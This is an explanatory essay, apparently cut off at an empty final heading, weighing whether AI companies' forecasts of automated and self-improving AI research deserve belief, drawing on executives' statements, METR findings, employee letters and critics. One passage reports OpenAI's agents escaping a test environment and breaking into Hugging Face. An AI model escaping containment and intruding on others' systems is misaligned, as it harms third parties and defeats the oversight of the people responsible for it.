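# Should AI companies' forecasts of fully autonomous AI research be believed?

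## What the companies have forecast

Automated AI research is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to build better AI. The leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hope to hand more and more of this work to their own systems, and some of their leaders have said how far they expect this to go by particular dates. OpenAI wants an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. How far outsiders should believe such statements depends first on what the speakers actually said, which is often less than the headlines suggested.

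In fully autonomous AI research, AI does everything from choosing the question to judging the result, with no human direction. People in the field use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for AI systems designing and building their successors, which then do the same. Some of them expect this to lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI suddenly starts improving extremely fast.

Investors have a lot of money at stake in whether the forecast dates are right. When OpenAI announced its goal in October 2025, it also outlined a plan for roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Spending on that scale is easier to justify if machines will soon be doing valuable research. Governments need time to prepare. Some heads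 of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that matches people across most intellectual work) within one to four years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. If those leaders are right, governments would have to do much of their preparation in a far shorter time, or it would come too late. For the public, the forecasts matter for work and safety, among other things. Anthropic itself warns in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control over AI systems.

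### What AI research consists of

Most AI research is less exotic than it sounds. Suppose researchers suspect that a model would learn arithmetic faster if its training data put the easy problems first. They have to decide whether the idea deserves time and computing power. If it does, they design a fair test, such as training two small models that differ only in the order of their data. They write the code, prepare the data, run the training on specialised chips and watch for crashes. Afterwards they work out whether any difference between the two models is real or due to chance, and whether to use the method in the next large and very expensive training run.

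*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, expands this sequence into a list of more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch made its own list because O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, is too broad on AI research to be much use for tracking automation. Its nearest entry is "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". In Epoch's list, "run" covers watching training runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy and keeping the finished model available to users. "Decide" covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources, so it comes up at both the start and the end of a project.

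They also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives. At 4 it does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5 it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, as the researchers readily admit, but scoring tasks one at a time shows how a company could reach 5 on monitoring training runs and still be at 1 on deciding what to train. Research without people needs every indispensable task at 5. (Some tasks may simply disappear. AI systems that have other ways of sharing results may never need to write each other summary memos.)

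### A ladder of autonomy

The companies' statements are hard to compare as they stand, because each speaker describes a different amount of independence. Five rungs are enough to sort them:

1. **Code on request.** A person knows what is needed and asks for a piece of it. Anthropic places this stage in 2023 to 2025, when its staff copied short snippets from a chatbot into their own files.
2. **Specified tasks.** A person hands over a defined job, such as repairing a broken export button. The AI system edits the files, runs the code and checks the result. Systems that act in this way, over many steps, go by the name of agents.
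3. **Research intern.** The system does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.
4. **Whole projects.** The system forms hypotheses, runs the experiments and writes up the results. People choose which projects matter and judge what comes out of them.
5. **Own successor.** The system does everything needed to produce a better system, including the choosing and the judging. Only here does full autonomy begin.

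The rungs are not evenly spaced. Moving from an intern's work to whole projects mostly requires working for longer and more reliably. The top rung requires judging which problems are worth solving and which results to trust, and Anthropic says that large gaps persist between its model Claude and skilled people in this kind of judgement. OpenAI puts itself on the intern rung. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, it announced that it had reached its intern goal on time, and added, "People still set our research priorities".

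### The dated statements

OpenAI has described its March 2028 target in several ways. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first spoke of a "true automated AI researcher" around a livestream on 28 October 2025. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said on the livestream that this meant a system able to take on larger research projects autonomously, from hypothesis to write-up, with limited human supervision. By March 2026 Pachocki was describing "a whole research lab in a data center", in an interview reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). The target was much more modest in June, when *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said that by March 2028 AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its human researchers, and that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". In September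 the company said it was building a researcher that can work "under human supervision".

As currently worded, OpenAI's March 2028 deadline could be met with people still choosing the questions and judging the answers. It fits the level at which AI carries out whole projects, or possibly a slightly lower one. Anyone who cites it as OpenAI's date for full autonomy is claiming more than the company has promised.

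The wording of the intern goal also changed. In October 2025 Pachocki said the near-term aim was to show that the intern could handle end-to-end packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments. The definition OpenAI used when it announced success in September 2026 covers well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them a few days long, but not proposing follow-on experiments. The few-days standard had already appeared in Heaven's article in March, so OpenAI did not introduce it when it announced success. OpenAI set the test, took the measurements and announced the result. It had not agreed with any outsider on resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance that decide whether a forecast came true.

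Clark's forecast describes more autonomy than any OpenAI forecast with a date. In May 2026 he gave a probability of 60% or more that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, as reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He described a system that a person could tell to "make a better version of yourself" and that would do so "completely autonomously". A person would still give the order, and the forecast covers only one successor, not a chain of them. Still, it describes the highest level of autonomy, and its stated probability and date make it the most testable of the strong claims.

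It is also Clark's personal forecast. A month later Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with a colleague, Marina Favaro, and which is more guarded. Its timeline gives the date for AI building AI as "20XX?". Favaro and Clark say of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable, and they sketch three futures. They think the first, in which progress stalls, is unlikely. They believe the evidence points to the second, in which AI does much of the development work while people still set directions and judge results. They call the third plausible, in which AI systems build their own successors. This is compatible with Clark's estimate of 60%, because the second future could turn into the third within two years, but it would be a mistake to quote that estimate as the company's position.

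Anthropic's best-known corporate forecast dates from March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, able to work on their own for days or weeks. The forecast period has now begun. Anthropic was forecasting general ability and did not directly predict who would be steering AI research.

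Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, moved his forecast for AGI earlier during 2026, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article in the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻. In April he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and in October two to three. Some of that change is only the passage of time, but the forecast dates also moved. The June range ran from mid-2029 to mid-2031, and the October range runs from late 2028 to late 2029. The early end is about eight months earlier and the late end about twenty, which means he became much more certain as well as more optimistic.

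Shane Legg, a co-founder of the same company, has made separate forecasts for "minimal" and "full" AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies. In an interview with the broadcaster Hannah Fry, released in December 2025, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

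Statements from the other two large American developers are less specific. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists that forecast as missed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in July 2025 that the company had begun to see its systems slowly improve themselves and that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) was in sight, but he gave no date for it.

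| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Research intern |
| Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Whole projects |
| Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI | June 2026 | AI "may" do "a significant fraction of our research", "in tandem with our own researchers" | March 2028 | Between research intern and whole projects |
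| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated researcher that can work "under human supervision" | March 2028 | Whole projects |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI", at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Unstated; whole projects at most |
| Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | "More likely than not", an AI that makes a better version of itself "completely autonomously" | End of 2028 | Own successor |
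| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI, with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years | Unstated; would include the ability for whole projects |
| Legg, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Minimal AGI", 50% likely | By 2028 | Unstated; perhaps research intern |
| Musk, xAI | 2024 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Unstated |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | Superintelligence is in sight | None | Unstated |

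The last column is a matter of interpretation wherever the speaker was not talking about AI research, which is half the table.

### What "AGI" lets a speaker mean

Hassabis and Legg, both at DeepMind, give different dates for similar versions of AGI. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with every cognitive ability people have. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, which a system would pass if it could arrive at general relativity after being trained only on what people knew in 1911. Such a system is close to what Legg calls full AGI. Legg's timetable, which he gave to Fry, puts full AGI between about 2031 and 2034, at least a year after Hassabis's forecast range ends in late 2029. A headline reading "DeepMind expects AGI by 2028" would fit Legg's forecast for minimal AGI but leave out this disagreement.

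The term AGI can be used even more loosely. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there" when asked about AGI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. In the same month as Brockman's interview, OpenAI was reporting that its systems had reached the level of a research intern and that people still made the decisions. Brockman's statement and OpenAI's report can both be true if AGI means something well short of a machine that can run a research programme.

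Researchers' forecasts also vary by decades depending on the definition used. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put the machines to work, the median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues do not think definitions explain all of the disagreement, because experts who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree widely.

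"RSI" may be going the same way. On the day of OpenAI's September report, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) remarked that recursive self-improvement looked like the company's "new AGI" and noted that the report never spells out the abbreviation. The complaint has some substance, because OpenAI uses "progress toward RSI" for the growing use of coding agents by its human researchers and "full RSI" for something it says it does not yet know how to reach safely. A reader who sees only the abbreviation can easily mistake the growing use of coding agents for full RSI.

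### Five kinds of statement

The kind of commitment a speaker is making matters as well as the rung. Press coverage conflates at least five kinds, and each can turn out wrong in a different way.

A goal is something the speaker intends to bring about, and missing it doesn't show that the speaker believed anything false. Altman said of the 2028 target, "We may totally fail at this goal." A forecast, such as Clark's, states what the speaker expects to happen, ideally with a probability, and can be scored once the date has passed. A single miss would not refute a 60% forecast; that would take a run of misses. A report of present fact is already true or false when the speaker makes it. OpenAI's announcement that it had an automated intern is such a report, but it is hard for outsiders to check because the company holds the measurements.

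Pachocki published a warning on the same weekend as OpenAI's progress report. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he argued faster AI progress was creating new dangers, and that he called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Warnings are usually meant to make people act, and one can be well founded even if the harm never comes, perhaps because people listened. The absence of disaster is therefore weak evidence against the person who gave the warning.

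Legal disclosures are statements the law requires a company to make to regulators and investors. American securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements in the document it files before selling shares to the public, and the statutory protection for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings. Lawyers therefore check each sentence more carefully than anyone checks what is said on a livestream. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), noted that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of this document on the same day it published its June plan in a blog post, and doubted that this was pure coincidence. Because the draft was confidential, readers that day could not compare the blog post with what OpenAI was telling the regulator.

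One text often mixes several of these. OpenAI says within a few paragraphs of its September report that it aims to build an automated researcher (goal), that it has reached the intern stage (present fact), and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace with what its systems can do (warning). A reader has to judge the credibility of each statement separately.

Press reports of the October 2025 livestream turned OpenAI's goal into a prediction, and a system with limited human supervision into one with none. Altman had spoken of internal goals and said OpenAI might fail to meet them. Bellan (2025), in TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, used "will have" in the headline, although the article's first lines say more carefully that OpenAI was "tracking toward" such a system. Stephanie Palazzolo, writing in The Information, called the dates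 a "very specific prediction". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* referred to "full-blown AGI researchers" in its headline and described fully independent ones in the article.

The journalists had some reason to read the goal as a forecast. Altman also told viewers that he expected OpenAI's systems to make small discoveries in 2026 and possibly big ones by 2028, which is a forecast, and publishing a month and a year for a goal encourages people to treat it as an estimate. OpenAI has since treated the date as an estimate itself. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki introduced the March 2028 date with the words "our internal belief", though by then the belief was only that AI may be doing a significant fraction of the research.

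## The case for believing the companies

The simplest reason to believe the companies is that they have information nobody else has. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, studied internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The result shocked many people who follow AI closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found their shock harder to understand than the result, because people with inside information "were already shouting from the rooftops" that it pointed to very fast progress.

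Mowshowitz doesn't number his reasons, but the case that he and others make comes down to four premises:

1. People inside the companies see models and data that outsiders do not.
2. They act as if they believe their forecasts, in what they spend, where they work and what they warn of.
3. Some observers who don't work for the companies expect the same thing as soon, or sooner.
4. Measured trends point the same way.

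What people at the companies spend and tell each other in private is mostly evidence that they believe their forecasts. Their access to unreleased models makes them well informed about the present, but they could still easily be wrong about 2028.

### What insiders can see

The companies use stronger models than they sell. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a system that its staff used "heavily" for coding and generating data but that the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders saw some of what one could do when an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann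 hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

The companies' greater access matters most for judging the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who plots only the public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once the internal models are included. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, adds that the companies run their systems with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users have, so they learn more even from public models.

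METR's investigation was a rare chance to compare insiders with outsiders, and Anthropic's figure was closer to METR's estimate than the outsiders' expectations were. METR estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Six weeks before METR reported this, Anthropic had put the factor at 1.5 or more in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either.

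But companies see in an unreleased model only what the public may see some months later, and March 2028 was still sixteen months away when METR reported. Beyond those few months, insiders have to extrapolate like everyone else, and Sarma and colleagues note that even people in the same organisation often disagree about timelines. The best reply is that insiders extrapolate from a later and more accurate starting point. A head start of a few months would make little difference to a twenty-year forecast, but it helps somewhat with a two-year one. It makes the companies more reliable about how fast research is going now than about whether it will ever be done without people.

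### Money as evidence of belief

Investment can serve as an implicit forecast, because companies lose money if they're wrong. Firms such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Sarma and colleagues. By comparison, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Kahn reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI evidently thinks that agents help with research, though this spending doesn't show whether it expects full autonomy.

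Sarma and colleagues see three problems with treating the big investments as forecasts. The firms with the largest investments often make the boldest predictions, so the spending and the predictions reinforce each other and aren't separate evidence. A few very rich companies may have nowhere better to put their money. And a firm may spend because it fears a rival will succeed first.

OpenAI's founders feared Google as a rival from the start. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, later his co-founder, that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In January 2018 Musk warned his colleagues that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and called for immediate and dramatic action.

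Defenders of the companies can answer that executives wouldn't fear a rival automating AI research first unless they thought it could happen. That is true, but even a small chance could justify heavy investment. Suppose a company would lose $5 trillion if a rival got there first, and puts the chance of that at one in ten. It could sensibly spend up to $500 billion to remove the risk, while thinking it 90% likely that no rival would do so. Heavy investment is therefore good evidence that executives take the possibility seriously, but much weaker evidence that they think it more likely than not.

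### What OpenAI's founders told one another

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made many of the founders' early emails public, and Field catalogues the trial exhibits in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In November 2015 Musk offered OpenAI his time, even if his other companies suffered, reasoning that if he really thought AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief".

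The most revealing exchange took place in September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over who would run a new for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he feared Demis Hassabis might create one at DeepMind. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

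The founders' emails show them arguing in private over who would control AGI, which did not exist. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI was only a slogan for investors. But the emails also show that the founders doubted one another's motives, so an outsider who doubts them too is hardly being cynical.

They also show that the belief came before most of the evidence. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that within three years robotics should be "completely solved" and AI should have solved a long-standing unproven theorem. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI. He was broadly right about the direction, since AI did go on to prove famous theorems, but it did so years after his deadline. Robotics was nowhere near solved by 2020, and OpenAI's current computing plans run to more than a hundred times his budget. Sutskever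 was partly making a pitch, since Musk was paying many of the bills, but nothing suggests that he didn't mean it, and he knew as much about the technology as anyone alive.

### What the employees fear

On 28 July 2026 employees of rival AI companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing development if that became necessary. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub copy of the letter's public pages, listed 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic signed, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Tyler Johnston,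 who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, called agreement among such bitter rivals "striking" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The letter gives no date, and "could be close" commits the signatories to very little, but some of their comments are more specific. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude. He wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud no longer writes code and thinks AI development may reach a point where it "involves almost no human input". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, fears every path he can see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now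 rather wishes they were harder to find.

Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed the letter even though he does not think the current pace is dangerous. He thinks automated research could make it dangerous within a couple of years. Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those percentages probably understate agreement, since the companies also employ salespeople and recruiters with no special view of the research. But signing took little courage, at least after Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter.

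Other employees have said more. Jacob Coxon signed the letter while at Anthropic and resigned in September, accusing the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two colleagues who stayed backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI act as people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

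If executives were inflating their claims to impress investors, some of their staff would probably tell reporters so anonymously. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and they had the opposite complaint. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

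OpenAI has also acted on such fears. In July its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August over possible "critical" hacking abilities. Economists call an act like this a costly signal, meaning one that would be expensive for somebody who didn't believe what it implied. OpenAI gave up little in this case, because it began rolling Astra out within about a month.

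Together this is strong evidence that the companies are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right, because people who expect AI to transform the world are the most likely to join them, and skeptics mostly work elsewhere. A company could therefore be full of sincere believers whether or not the belief was true. Marks's remark about senior staff also fits this explanation. They may worry more because they have seen more, or because the strongest believers founded the companies and rose in them.

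Selection can't explain everything, though. Matthew Rahtz, who has spent three years at Google testing what AI can do, called the recent pace "a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan wrote that progress keeps surprising her however often she updates her predictions. If people who already expected a lot from AI keep being surprised by how fast it moves, they are learning from the evidence. But most of these fears are about danger. Hubinger's 10% covers a decade, so he could believe it and still think Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 is years too early.

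### Outsiders who expect it sooner

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on its Anthropic investigation or see the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version that its findings, taken at face value, point to "much shorter timelines than most external researchers" had projected (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Another outside forecaster, Benjamin Todd, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year, a year ahead of Clark's deadline. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

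These three are hardly independent of one another. They all relied on what Anthropic had let METR or the public see. Mowshowitz's post quotes both Cotra and Todd. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her modelling, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for comments. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. A mistake in Anthropic's data, or an assumption common in this circle, would mislead all three.

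Cotra, Greenblatt and the METR team did not start out agreeing with the companies. Sarma and colleagues recall that Cotra's 2020 model put the median arrival of AGI at around 2050. Greenblatt and the METR team had expected less acceleration than METR found. If they had simply been echoing the companies, the report would not have surprised them. Their change of mind should therefore count for something, but roughly as one careful reading of Anthropic's evidence rather than as several separate confirmations.

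Forecasters further from the AI companies tend to give later dates, but they have moved towards the companies' forecasts. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That is still later than the companies' dates, even though the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many.

### Trends in what AI can do

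METR also tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish on their own half the time, measured by how long the same tasks take skilled people. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. If it stood at three working days in September 2026, when OpenAI announced its intern, the same rate would bring it to roughly eighteen working days by March 2028, after about two and a half doublings. A doubling time of four months would bring it to more than three months of work. Either would be long enough for a real research project, so OpenAI's target is at least in line with the trend.

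Sarma and colleagues warn that trends can mislead because test questions leak into training data, developers tune their systems to the tests, and extrapolation can't predict a plateau. The best answer is that different measures agree. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and leaked test questions can't inflate that figure. But computing power is an input to research, and task length measures work that a person has already chosen and specified. The trends therefore support OpenAI's goal of automating whole projects better than they support Clark's forecast of an AI that builds its own successor.

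## The case for treating the forecasts as salesmanship

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote online that the large AI companies were all boarding a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. The paper also proposed that rival companies prepare for a coordinated slowdown, but Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't believe Anthropic meant it. He said of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead". Scientific American reported both reactions in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

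People who call the forecasts salesmanship usually rely on one or more of three arguments. The first is that predicting an early date attracts money and staff. The second is that warnings of danger advertise a product's power and may lead to rules that keep rivals out. The third is that large expectations change what people do, even if those expectations are wrong. Critics often fail to separate these arguments, but each needs different evidence, and there is some tension between the fundraising and advertising arguments.

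### Near deadlines bring in money and staff

The German AI researcher Kristian Kersting said in Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*, that the AI companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". An investor who expects AGI in 2028 rather than 2045 has to buy now instead of waiting, and a talented researcher choosing between job offers is in much the same position.

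The forecasts can serve as salesmanship without anyone lying. Many investors openly urge founders to describe the most ambitious version of their product, according to Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, which describes the people who do so as indifferent to whether the story is true. Even scrupulous founders could collectively give the public a misleading picture. Suppose ten of them honestly expect AGI at dates from 2028 to 2060. Investors give most of their money to those with early dates, because they need it soon. A few years later the public hears mainly from the founders who got the money, so the typical forecast it hears is earlier than that of the original ten.

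The critics' favourite example comes from Anthropic's share sale. On 10 November 2026 the company set a price range that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion. In a video for the launch, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the AI companies' most persistent critics, collected the replies in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026). The cardiologist Eric Topol called the goal impossible. Dave Ricks, head of the drug company Eli Lilly, thought it "not likely", because most of biology is still unmapped and human trials take so long. The German politician Karl Lauterbach also rejected the timeline, according to Constantin (2026) in *Can AI cure cancer?*.

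Several of these people are enthusiastic about AI. Topol says he is very optimistic about what AI can do for health and considers himself a "superfan" of Demis Hassabis, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. Hostility to AI can't explain why people like that call a deadline impossible.

The doctors' objection doesn't apply very well to AI research, though. Cures are slow partly because researchers have to test drugs on patients and wait, whereas most AI experiments run on computers. But the doctors did show that Amodei will give investors a confident date, softened only by "I think", that specialists in the field find absurd. That is a good reason to trust his other dates less, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

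Marcus argues in *Just say no to Anthropic’s IPO* (2026) that the idea that Anthropic is worth trillions comes mostly from projections made in May, when its revenue was growing fastest. Revenue grew 147% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and the company has nearly $900 billion in future commitments. A company in that position badly needs investors to believe that something enormous is coming. Marcus admits that the share filing is candid about the problems "to some degree". He had also noted, in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion fantasy* (2026), that Anthropic sometimes asked job applicants whether they could accept its stock going to zero. That is an odd question for a company that recruits by promising riches, although it could also help the company find applicants who believe in it.

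Some evidence that looks independent also reached the public through Anthropic. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that the report came out about two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Anthropic also redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Salvaggio is right that outsiders therefore can't check the estimate properly. But it would be strange for a company mainly trying to impress investors to withhold the best evidence for a flattering conclusion. Anthropic's explanation, that the evidence could help competitors, makes more sense.

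### Warnings of danger advertise power

A company that warns of an AI system that could escape its makers' control is also boasting about its engineers, because such a system would have to be very capable. A drug company gets no similar benefit from listing side effects. Kersting parodied the message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". In April 2026, Anthropic refused to release its Mythos model to the public on the grounds that it was too good at finding security flaws. To people who share his suspicion, this looked like part of the same pattern.

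David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. On this view, Anthropic wants expensive safety rules because it can afford them and smaller competitors can't. Anthropic rejects the accusation. Critics can also cite Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, which reports that in February the company dropped its promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Four months later it called for a pause, but only if several well-resourced companies in more than one country stopped under the same conditions. That offer commits Anthropic to little if nobody expects the others to accept.

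A sincere company that thought stopping alone was useless would make the same offer, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had given roughly that reason for dropping the promise. Another problem with Sacks's theory is that rules only rich companies can afford might shut out start-ups but would do little to hold back OpenAI or Google, the rivals Anthropic has most reason to fear.

People who make this argument often use the word "criti-hype", which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel originally coined to criticise critics and academics who take a company's boasts at face value and turn them into dangers. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow's example of Meta, which benefits when investors believe that its advertising has almost magical power over what people buy. A critic who warns the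 public about this power is therefore doing some of Meta's marketing. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's later complaint that such critics study the newest technology in the news and neglect older technologies that are already hurting people. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the term to people who predict disaster while selling something, and that broader sense is now common.

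In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna attack both the people who promise paradise and the people who predict extinction, arguing that both tell the public an enormously powerful AI is coming. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and asks why the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, set off a political panic. He answers that journalists assume the people who build the technology must know best.

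This is the critics' best reply to the claim that insiders see more. Working on a model teaches someone a lot about that model but much less about whether AI will wipe out humanity, which depends on governments, rival companies and a good deal of luck. Automated AI research is much closer to the insiders' daily work, though, so Bender's objection is weaker against Clark's forecast than against Coxon's fear.

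Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and is one of the industry's harshest critics, thinks the advertising theory is wrong. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called executives' talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He believes Amodei is "completely deluded", which would imply that Amodei is sincere. Ball takes a position between the two, arguing that the technology companies cultivated a myth about their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it.

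The warnings do expose the companies to blame and lawsuits. A company that says its product might kill people gives future plaintiffs evidence to use against it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the incident the "responsibility of OpenAI management" rather than marvelling at the agents' abilities.

### Expectations that work whether or not they are true

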